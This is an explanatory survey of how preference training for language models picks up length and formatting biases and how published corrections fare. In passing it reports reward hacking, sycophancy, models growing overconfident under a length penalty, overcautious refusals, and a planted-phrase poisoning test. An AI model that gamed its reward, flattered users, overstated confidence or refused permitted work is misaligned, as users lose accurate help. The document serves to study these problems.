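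Hou and colleagues' method, bucket-based length balancing, sorts pairs into buckets by the absolute difference in length and then balances each bucket. Singhal and colleagues tried essentially the same thing in 2023, with mixed results. Hou and colleagues note that narrower buckets reduce the bias more, but they do not report the bucket width they used or how many pairs they lost.

They also report no comparison with a reward model trained on unbalanced data. Their reward ablation tests a different change, subtracting the score of a reference answer from each PPO reward. The closest evidence on balancing is therefore the length of the finished models' answers. PPO used the balanced reward model directly, and the DPO runs used it to help select the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows the models' average answer length and the score GPT-4 gave them on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark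 scored from 1 to 10.

| Training | 6-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 255 tokens, 4.58 | 306 tokens, 6.37 |
| DPO | 428 tokens, 4.80 | 411 tokens, 6.68 |
| PPO | 237 tokens, 4.90 | 380 tokens, 6.75 |

In three of the four preference-trained models, answers grew by between 24% and 67%. Balancing the reward model's data didn't prevent this, though the answers might have grown even more without it. The exception is the small model trained with PPO. Its answers became 7% shorter and still scored higher than the DPO model's, which were 80% longer, so extra length can't explain its improvement. (The paper's text says that every model's answers became longer, but its own figures contradict this.)

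ChatGLM's reward model was still usable after balancing. The larger version agreed with human choices on 65% of test pairs, whereas the balanced WebGPT reward model in the 2023 study performed close to chance. ChatGLM had about eleven times as many comparisons as WebGPT, so it could lose some with less harm. Human judges preferred the 32-billion-parameter PPO model to its starting point in 30% of comparisons, preferred the starting point in 15%, and judged the rest ties. The PPO answers were 24% longer, so length may have contributed to that result.

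### How Olmo 3 builds its preference pairs

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and code as well as the models. The Instruct versions answer directly, without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues trained them in three stages (*Olmo 3*, 2025): supervised fine-tuning, DPO on about 260,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning.

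Olmo 3's developers used length-normalised DPO but still had to filter their preference pairs by length. This fits the evidence that much of the verbosity of DPO-trained models comes from the preference labels.

In many of the pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. This rule comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which found that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. In that study, GPT-4o's judgments matched a similar rule on 80.5% of pairs.

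For other pairs, GPT-4.1 scored four responses to each prompt, and Ettinger and colleagues used the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. An earlier version of this pipeline had not improved on the data from Olmo 2, probably because most of the models supplying responses were strong and there was too little contrast between them. The team then required exactly two of the four responses to come from weaker models.

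The next table shows average scores across nine benchmarks for a development version with 7 billion parameters.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 |
| First version of the new judge pipeline | 55.4 |
| With weaker models included | 56.3 |
| With the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Pairs from the large and small Qwen models | 57.6 |
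| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 |

GPT-4.1 also judged AlpacaEval, one of the nine benchmarks, but any advantage this gave the pairs it had labelled explains little of their gain there. The Qwen pairs, which GPT-4.1 didn't label, raised the AlpacaEval score from 23.8 to 46.1, almost as high as the 47.0 reached with the improved judge pipeline.

The dataset also includes 10,000 prompts for conversations with several turns. The two responses in each of these pairs differ only in the last turn, so the label can't reflect a difference earlier in the conversation. The responses came either from the same two Qwen models or from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

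### A 100-token limit for chat

Both main sources favoured long responses, because GPT-4.1 tended to prefer them and larger models tend to write more than smaller ones. Before filtering, the chosen response was longer by at least 538 tokens in about a fifth of the judge-labelled pairs and by at least 564 tokens in about a fifth of the Qwen pairs, or roughly 400 words in both cases.

Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens, but only for chat and multi-turn conversations. They did not filter the rest of the data because longer responses had helped with reasoning. If "chat" means the prompts from WildChat and OpenAssistant, two collections of user conversations, the filtered parts make up about 16% of the prompts in the final dataset. It is unclear from the description whether the limit also removed pairs whose rejected response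 was much longer.

The team tried several limits, picked the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for each, and compared scores with output lengths. They also ran informal "vibe tests". According to the paper, length control substantially shortened the answers and lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME and MATH. The model with shorter answers almost always did better in the vibe tests, and the team accepted the lower scores.

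The paper gives no figures for the change in length or the lost points, so outsiders can't work out how many points the model lost per token saved. DPO still raised the final 7-billion-parameter model's published scores from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH and from 6.7 to 23.5 on AIME 2024. The lost points are therefore relative to DPO without length control, which would have raised these scores further.

The team then started reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints. One had the best average score, and the other, trained with length-controlled DPO, scored slightly lower but did better in the informal tests. They report that the length-controlled checkpoint eventually led to the better model. On most benchmarks, training from it also improved scores more steadily, while training from the other showed earlier signs of instability or decline. The final 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.3 on MATH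 and 44.3 on AIME 2024.

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that this happened because reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter model limited responses to 8,192 tokens. A model that already uses 7,000 tokens on a hard problem has little room for more reasoning, whereas one that uses 4,000 can double its response length. However, the scores hardly changed when the team tried a 16,000-token limit, which counts against their explanation unless they tested the longer limit only on models that already wrote concisely.

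The team also varied the learning rate and the amount of data, so the two checkpoints may have differed in more than length control. The result is encouraging but weak evidence that the filter itself improved reinforcement learning.

Filtering samples during reinforcement learning had a different effect. In a separate experiment that started from the base model, the team tried the overlong filtering used in DAPO. The model's responses became longer on average, as in some earlier tests, and training became less stable, so the team abandoned the technique.

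### What else a length filter removes

A length filter removes pairs whether the longer answer contains padding or useful detail. Suppose a 100-token limit removes 500 of 1,000 chat pairs. In 350 of these, the judge rightly preferred the longer answer because it supplied something the user needed. In another 100, the judge wrongly preferred padding, and in the last 50, the judge rightly preferred the shorter answer. The filter removes 100 misleading pairs but also 400 correct ones, including 50 that would have taught the policy to be brief.

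Filtering by length can also reduce the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. If the small Qwen model gives a thin answer and the large one gives a full explanation, the pair probably differs greatly in both length and quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes an experiment on 21 datasets, each pairing two Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The benefit of DPO increased with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. By that measure, a filter that reduces the gap from 1.2 points to 0.8 should do little harm, but one that reduces it from 0.6 to 0.3 could remove much of the benefit.

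Length filtering also changes the mix of prompts, because questions with short answers are more likely to pass the filter. This can affect scores unexpectedly. When Ettinger and colleagues removed chat prompts from a development mix of 100,000 pairs, the score on a coding benchmark fell from 68.5 to 59.3. Their length filter removed only some of the chat pairs, so its effect was presumably smaller, but the different mix could still cause part of any change in scores.

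Pairs that pass the filter can still contain a length bias that DPO exaggerates. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* demonstrates this kind of exaggeration with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO on pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had three headings, it wrote 6.1, about as many as before. When the chosen response had two headings and the rejected response had three, it wrote 1.1.

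Every pair in each of these runs had the same heading difference, but in real preference data the preferred response is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, so length should have a much weaker effect. Still, the experiment suggests that a small, consistent difference can matter more than its size implies, and a 100-token cap doesn't remove such differences. Developers could balance the pairs that remain after filtering, which in the invented example would mean dropping A or E.

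To measure a filter's effect, researchers should first compare the filtered data with a random subset of the same size. This controls for the amount of data, but not for any change the filter may make to the mix of prompts and quality gaps. A stricter control would replace each surviving pair with one from the full dataset that has the same type of prompt and a similar quality gap, whatever its length difference.

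If a model trained on all the pairs scored 80 on MATH, one trained on the matched control scored 78, and one trained on the filtered pairs scored 77, two of the three lost points would come from having fewer pairs or a different mix, and one from restricting length. To test the claim about reinforcement learning, researchers would also have to apply reinforcement learning to all three models.

Developers can also avoid dropping prompts. If they have four scored responses to a prompt, for example, they can pair two of similar length, provided that one is clearly better. This preserves the mix of prompts, although the quality gap within some pairs would still shrink.

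### Putting the length limit in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* introduces length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), which trains a model to follow a word limit in the prompt. This lets the user choose the length, whereas the filters above are all meant to produce a length that suits everyone.

LIFT starts with ordinary preference pairs and leaves out those whose responses differ in length by fewer than 10 words. It makes two new versions of each remaining pair by adding an instruction to answer within a given number of words. In one version, the limit is 10 words above the length of the longer response, so both responses satisfy it and LIFT keeps the original preference. In the other, the limit is a random point between the two lengths, so the longer response exceeds it and becomes the rejected one, even if it was originally preferred.

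If the lengths in the invented example are counted in words, the 300-word response in pair B still wins under a limit of 310 words, but the 180-word response wins under a limit of 240. In pair F, the 150-word response wins under both limits because it was already the chosen one. The policy is therefore trained on labels where the same long response wins or loses depending on the instruction, so a general preference for length can't explain them.

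The researchers applied this to 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant and obtained 5,954 new ones. The chosen response was the longer one in 1,894 of the original pairs, so 1,894 of the new pairs should reverse the original preference. (The paper gives this number as 1,083, which is the number of pairs whose chosen response was already shorter.) The researchers then ran DPO on the original and new pairs together.

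The table shows results on the word-limited version of AlpacaEval. Answers over the limit automatically lose, so the last column divides the win rate by the share of answers within the limit.

| Starting model and training | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, R-DPO | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
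| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 11.8% |

LIFT more than doubled the win rate compared with DPO, but nearly all of the gain came from obeying the length limit. Among answers within the limit, the two models won about equally often. This comparison is rough, since each model stayed within the limit on different prompts, but it suggests that LIFT didn't make the answers themselves much better or worse.

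R-DPO made the Llama 2 model write less but didn't teach it to aim for a particular length. When the researchers cut the length limits to a tenth of their original size, the model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded almost all of them, and the R-DPO model followed a similar trend. The model trained with LIFT exceeded fewer than 10%.

The researchers also used LIFT to vary the length of one model's answers on ordinary AlpacaEval. The model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length, even though this score is meant to correct for length.

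As tested, LIFT covers only upper length limits in a fixed wording, not requests such as "write at least 100 words". It also doesn't determine how long an answer should be when the user gives no limit. On ordinary prompts, LIFT's answers were shorter than ordinary DPO's for two of the four starting models and longer for the other two. A developer who wants shorter answers by default would still have to change the original pairs or the loss.

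## Removing length from the reward: a penalty that made a model overconfident

Filtering by length discards whole comparisons, including correct ones. Developers can instead keep every pair and adjust the reward so that an answer no longer scores higher just for being long. Several such adjustments have raised length-controlled win rates, but win rates don't measure whether another bias grew. In 2026, researchers checked for other biases and found that a length penalty had made a small model less accurate and more confident.

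### Three ways to correct a reward model

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs that add up to the full reward. Training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other not to. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other one.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, compared ODIN with an ordinary reward model by using each to label pairs for DPO on Gemma 2 9B. The model trained on ODIN's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for the one trained on the ordinary reward model's labels. Its answers averaged 1,559 characters, compared with 2,416.

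Their own method, the robust reward model (RRM), adds artificial pairs built from answers to other prompts. An answer to the right prompt beats an answer to a different one, and two answers to other prompts count as a tie. In the new pairs, a long, well-formatted answer often loses because it answers the wrong question, so length predicts the winner less well. Singhal and colleagues' random pairing was a simpler version of this idea. RRM's labels gave a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% with 1,723-character answers. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2% but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%.

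Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first measured the shape of the bias. They trained an ordinary reward model, then fitted a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The fitted curve rose in almost a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a penalty that charges the same for every token would fit it badly. Their method, FiMi-RM, then alternates between updating the small network and updating the reward model with the loss

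$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \big|\rho(r_\phi, \hat r)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual preference loss, $\hat r$ is the score predicted from length, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. The reward model has to keep ranking the pairs correctly while becoming less predictable from length. When the researchers used it to label pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5 7B, the length-controlled win rate was 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for an ordinary reward model, and the answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254.

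### What the penalty did to a small model

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested for side effects directly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model minus a length penalty:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100},$$

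where $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ was 0, 4 or 8. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer loses eight points for every 100 tokens. The team ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps.

The team then measured several things that the penalty wasn't meant to change. Each model answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated the probability that its answer was right, and another language model checked the answers. The models also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To measure sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), the team challenged the models' answers and recorded how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

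| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

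The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy didn't change. But at $\lambda = 8$ the models got many more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Their confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the models trained without a penalty were more confident in the correct one about 72% of the time, but this fell to 65% at $\lambda = 8$.

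The gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because their accuracy fell by 15 points while their confidence rose by only 4.

The runs with no penalty had the same trivia accuracy as the starting model and almost the same confidence. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, since GRPO alone didn't.

How the penalty caused the overconfidence is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can write longer, more qualified answers when uncertain, and that reward models tend to score confident answers above hedged ones, even when the hedged answer is correct. A hedge would then use up tokens without earning any reward, so a length penalty should remove it. But they didn't test whether their reward model favoured confidence in the trained policy's answers. They could have checked by regressing its scores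 on stated confidence, controlling for length.

The loss of hedges also doesn't explain why the models answered fewer questions correctly. Refusals might explain it, because the checker would presumably mark a refusal as wrong, but the team didn't count them. They consider refusals unlikely, partly because no rescaling of the confidence scores could explain the drop in accuracy. That argument rules out a change in how the models express confidence as the cause, but the models could still have refused more often.

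### One model, a strong penalty and a chosen feature

The harm is clear at only one penalty strength. At a more moderate strength, $\lambda = 4$, trivia accuracy fell by four points, which is within the uncertainty. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the unclear result to having only four seeds, but another explanation may be that a moderate penalty does little harm.

Even the stronger result varied greatly between runs. With 1,000 questions, sampling error for one model is about three points either way, but the interval at $\lambda = 8$ spans 29% to 52%. Because the result is an average of four runs, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 12 points between runs, so some may have lost very little accuracy and others a great deal.

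The penalty was also very strong compared with the KL term. At $\lambda = 8$, each token lowered the reward by 0.08 points, and $\beta$ was 0.02. If the formula for the optimal policy is taken at face value, each extra token that added no reward would make an answer about 55 times less likely. In the earlier padding example, each extra token changed the probability by only about 10%. Training stopped far short of this optimum, with answers only 17% shorter than without the penalty. A developer who used a weaker penalty, or a penalty that stopped at a target length, might not see the same side effects.

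Whether the penalty did harm overall depends on what the developer wants from the model. Lamparth and colleagues treat trivia accuracy as the measure of true quality and MMLU as a check on general ability. But they trained the models on chat prompts and report no win rate for the models' chat answers. Better chat answers might be worth some loss of trivia accuracy, although a 15-point loss would be hard to justify.

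They tracked two possible side effects, confidence and sycophancy, and found no significant change in sycophancy. Many other side effects were possible. A separate audit of the same reward model, which they cite, tested 17 features and found 10 that the reward model favoured but a strong judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and fabricated quotations.

Evidence from other models suggests that the side effect varies. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty for PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues described these refusals from examples and didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

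It is also unclear whether shortening answers makes a model more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. This suggests that pushing a model to be brief could also make it agree more. But when the same models gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on the poster, these had no reliable link to length. Another study they cite found the opposite pattern in training, where a policy that learned to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy became worse on both.

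### Why a test on stored responses can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. An invented example with two biased features, length and confidence, shows why this may not be enough. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

$$\tilde R = L + 0.5\,C + Q,$$

where $L$ is length, $C$ is confidence and $Q$ is true quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The correction subtracts $L$, leaving $0.5\,C + Q$.

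If the three features are independent in the stored responses, the correction appears to work very well. The reward's correlation with length falls from 0.67 to 0, and its correlation with true quality rises from 0.67 to 0.89. The weight on confidence is still 0.5, so that bias doesn't seem to have grown.

What happens to the policy depends on its own answers, where the features may be related in other ways. If they follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in the reference model's answers, the optimal policy shifts their averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $c$ is the list of weights in the reward. Removing a weight $a$ on length therefore changes the average of any feature $k$ by

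$$\Delta_k = -\frac{a\,\Sigma_{kL}}{\beta}.$$

With $a = \beta = 1$, this is the negative of the feature's correlation with length. If the model's longer answers tend to be less confident, rewarding length was also lowering confidence. Removing that reward lets confidence rise, even though confidence's own weight hasn't changed.

The table shows the result for four different reference models. In every case the correction reduces average length by one standard deviation.

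| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and stored responses, so every score computed from those responses is also the same. Lamparth and colleagues call it bias substitution when another unwanted feature changes and true quality does not improve. In overcorrection, quality falls but the other unwanted features do not change.

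Their theorem generalises this point. It fixes $\beta$, the test responses, the original reward, the correction, the true reward, and the list of features, including which ones are irrelevant to quality. Four reference models then exist for which any test on those responses gives identical results, although the optimised policies have the four different outcomes. This holds even if the test uses the true reward, so a perfect judge of the stored responses wouldn't help.

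The theorem shows that the outcomes can be indistinguishable, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The proof assumes normally distributed features, rewards that are weighted sums of those features, and policies that reach the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. It also assumes that the test responses don't come from the reference model. If the developer in the example had sampled answers from the reference model, they could have seen the correlation of −0.4 and predicted the rise in confidence.

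### Length corrections under best-of-n selection

Published corrections can also do well when tested on pooled responses but badly when a reward model is used to select answers. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed fitting a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracting it from every score, which requires no retraining. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on five reward models. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the one each reward model scored highest, before and after the correction.

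With all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-$n$ selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For the four newer reward models, the within-prompt correlation was now negative. The largest change was from +0.09 to −0.23, which turned a mild preference for longer answers into a stronger preference for shorter ones.

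The effect on quality was small and mixed. The corrected picks had length-controlled win rates between 48.2% and 51.2% against the answers picked without the correction. Two of the five win rates were significantly below 50% and two were above. The clearest loss was on grade-school mathematics, where one reward model's picks fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

A method from Fein and colleagues did better. It finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long responses from short ones, and removes it. Four of the five reward models then had win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%, but the fifth fell to 46.2%. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, and the team ran the curve-fitting method at a single untuned strength, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently. The team also didn't measure other features of the selected answers, so these failures could be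 overcorrection or bias substitution.

### Thirty methods and a broader test

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared without another one growing.

Five of the works had evidence of lower quality in at least one setting, though for two the evidence came from the best-of-$n$ tests above. Twelve others, including ODIN, RRM and FiMi-RM, reported better answers from the trained policy but didn't measure enough other features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. The classification involves some judgement. For example, length-regularised DPO is among the five because its win rate on TL;DR fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting, a drop that Park and colleagues described as not statistically significant.

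The review found only that measurements were missing, and most of these methods may work as intended. Its standard is demanding, and earlier researchers had no reason to aim for it. But an ordinary evaluation would miss a problem like the one in the GRPO experiment. If the team had reported only length and MMLU, the penalty would have looked harmless.

They recommend using the corrected reward in best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run, then measuring the quality of the resulting answers along with, at a minimum, their length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should repeat the test with at least two reference models from different families, which the GRPO experiment didn't do. They should also report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, because halving every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$, even though it leaves the rankings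 unchanged.

According to a second theorem, these measurements are enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by the changes in true quality and in the other features. In practice, developers can only estimate true quality, and a feature that isn't on their list can change unnoticed.

Checking a longer list of features makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests ten unrelated features at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Choosing the features in advance and repeating the training with several seeds would reduce this risk.

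Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker versions of the correction if quality falls. If subtracting half the estimated length effect improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful along with the bias.

### Prompts that need long answers

Some questions need long answers, which a reward model that ignores length may undervalue. Zhao and colleagues tested their reward models separately on pairs where people had chosen the longer response and pairs where people had chosen the shorter one. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B.

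| Reward model | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

FiMi-RM was much better at recognising when the shorter response was preferred, but its error rate rose from 19% to 31% on pairs where the longer response was preferred. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model lost a shortcut rather than ability, since always picking the longer response would get every one of those pairs right without any understanding. This is probably part of the explanation. But in some of those pairs the user needed the extra detail, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish losing the shortcut from failing to recognise useful detail.

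Bu and colleagues (2025) examined prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Lamparth and colleagues report that both length balancing and ODIN's two-output design more than doubled the failure rate on these prompts. Balancing also made the policy worse. After PPO, a GPT-4o judge preferred the policy trained with the balanced reward model in 25% of comparisons and the one trained with the uncorrected reward model in 45%. The balanced policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model, so it had probably learned to leave out useful content.

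Bu and colleagues' alternative keeps ODIN's length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, so a long answer can still earn a higher reward when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation. The policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons against the uncorrected one and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens instead of 261. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that adjusting for length prompt by prompt is better than removing its effect everywhere.

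### Formatting biases from very little data

A formatting bias can be hard to notice in the data. The one in *From Lists to Emojis* came from less than 1% of the training data. A developer who read 100 pairs at random would expect to see at most one biased pair, and the biased pairs would barely change the average response length.

ODIN and FiMi-RM can correct such a bias only after someone has noticed it, because their developers have to choose which feature to remove. RRM's artificial pairs don't require anyone to identify the bias first. To test this, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added it to some of the candidate answers in best-of-$n$ selection. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did. RRM's training data also included the phrase in answers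 to the wrong prompt, which lost or tied, so the phrase was a less reliable sign of a good answer.

The planted phrase was at least ten times as common as the biased examples in *From Lists to Emojis*, so this result doesn't show that RRM would remove a rarer pattern. The phrase was also an easy case because it was useless for every prompt, whereas a numbered list suits a recipe but not a condolence letter. RRM's extra pairs teach the reward model that a list doesn't make up for answering the wrong question, but they add no information about which questions should be answered with a list.

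## Choosing preference pairs from many sampled responses

The more responses a developer ranks with a reward model, the more that model's remaining biases determine which responses go into the training data. This matters most when developers make preference pairs without human labels. They sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the policy, score them with a reward model or a judge, and use the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Then they run DPO on the pairs.

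Sampling five responses per prompt is common, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used four. When researchers raised the number into the hundreds, the trained policies stopped improving and some got worse. This happened even though sampling more responses takes only computing time and should give a better best response and a clearer contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

### What a larger n selects for

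If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 200 is 2.75 standard deviations above it. The lowest scores are on average equally far below the mean. Any feature of the responses that correlates with the score shifts in proportion.

Suppose that, among responses to the same prompt, score and length have a correlation of 0.3 and length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens. With $n = 5$, the chosen response is on average 70 tokens longer than the rejected one, and it is the longer of the two in about 69% of pairs. With $n = 200$, these figures rise to 165 tokens and 89%. Length therefore distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one much more reliably at the larger $n$, even though the reward model's bias is the same.

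In this example, a larger $n$ increases true quality and the bias in the same proportion. Drawing more samples becomes harmful if error makes up a larger share of the very highest scores than of ordinary high scores.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a related problem in mathematics, where an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each solution. Human experts checked solutions that the verifier had accepted. They found that 28% were wrong on problems where it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight.

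The increase comes from more hard problems entering the training data as $n$ grows, because each problem needs at least one accepted solution to form a pair. If a verifier accepts 5% of incorrect solutions, and the model solves an easy problem half the time, about 5% of the accepted solutions are incorrect. On a hard problem that the model solves 5% of the time, 49% are incorrect.

After DPO with two samples per problem, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 21.7 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 17.9 before training. With 16 samples per problem, it averaged 20.7, despite training on three times as many pairs. The decline is small, and extreme rejected responses can't explain it, because the rejected solution was picked at random from the failed ones.

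Rao and colleagues propose taking only two samples and, if both fail, asking the model to correct one of them using the known answer. This method scored 22.2 and took about a fifth of the time needed for 16 samples. Most of that advantage came from using fewer samples, since ordinary DPO with two samples scored only half a point lower and was equally fast.

### Twenty-one ways to pair 200 responses

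In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the usual rule on chat. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in an instruct version and a version they had fine-tuned themselves. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored 5 to 200 responses to each. They trained each policy for one epoch and tested it on AlpacaEval.

With the usual rule, drawing more samples did not reliably improve results on any of the four models. Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% in an extra run with 400.

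Xiao and colleagues then looked for a better pair among the same 200 responses. For each prompt they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores and picked seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each model and trained 84 policies in total.

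The best pair in most cases was $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu - 2\sigma$, which brought Llama 3 8B Instruct to 48.18%. The usual rule scored about 3 points lower with five samples and about 5 points lower when applied to all 200 (43.1%). A narrow pair, $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu + \sigma$, reached only 34.63%, still above the 23.8% before training.

The run with 400 samples shows the pattern most clearly. The table gives the length-controlled win rate for each combination that the researchers tested.

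| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 | |

Rejecting the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ instead of the lowest-scoring one added 7 points in one column and 11 in the other. Results changed little when the rejected response was chosen anywhere between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and the mean.

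Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop when the lowest-scoring response is used as the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues also tried rejected responses at $\mu - 3\sigma$ and $\mu - 4\sigma$, and report that these did no better. With 200 normally distributed scores, the lowest is usually less than three standard deviations below the mean, so all three rules would mostly pick the same response. The three runs are therefore roughly repeats of one experiment, and their results lay between 43.1% and 44.1%, well below the 48.1% at $\mu - 2\sigma$.

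### Reward hacking, overfitting or easy pairs

Reward hacking caused by errors in the chosen responses' scores does not seem to be the main problem. The highest of 400 scores should contain the most error, so choosing a response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ instead should have helped. But this change lowered performance by almost 3 points when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one, and raised it by at most 1.6 points with other rejected responses.

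Length doesn't explain the decline either. A policy that had learned to pad its answers would tend to have a lower length-controlled win rate but keep its raw win rate. Under the usual rule, the raw win rate fell from 47.9% with 5 samples to 42.0% with 400, a larger drop than in the length-controlled rate. The policy could still have learned some quirk of ArmoRM that the AlpacaEval judge doesn't share. Some of the lowest-scored responses may also be decent answers that the reward model scored too low, which an independent judge could check by grading them.

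Xiao and colleagues suspect that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one causes overfitting, because it gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they compared but not the best policy. They also argue from extreme value theory that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$. Once the gap is large, they say, the loss is almost flat and the policy has little left to learn.

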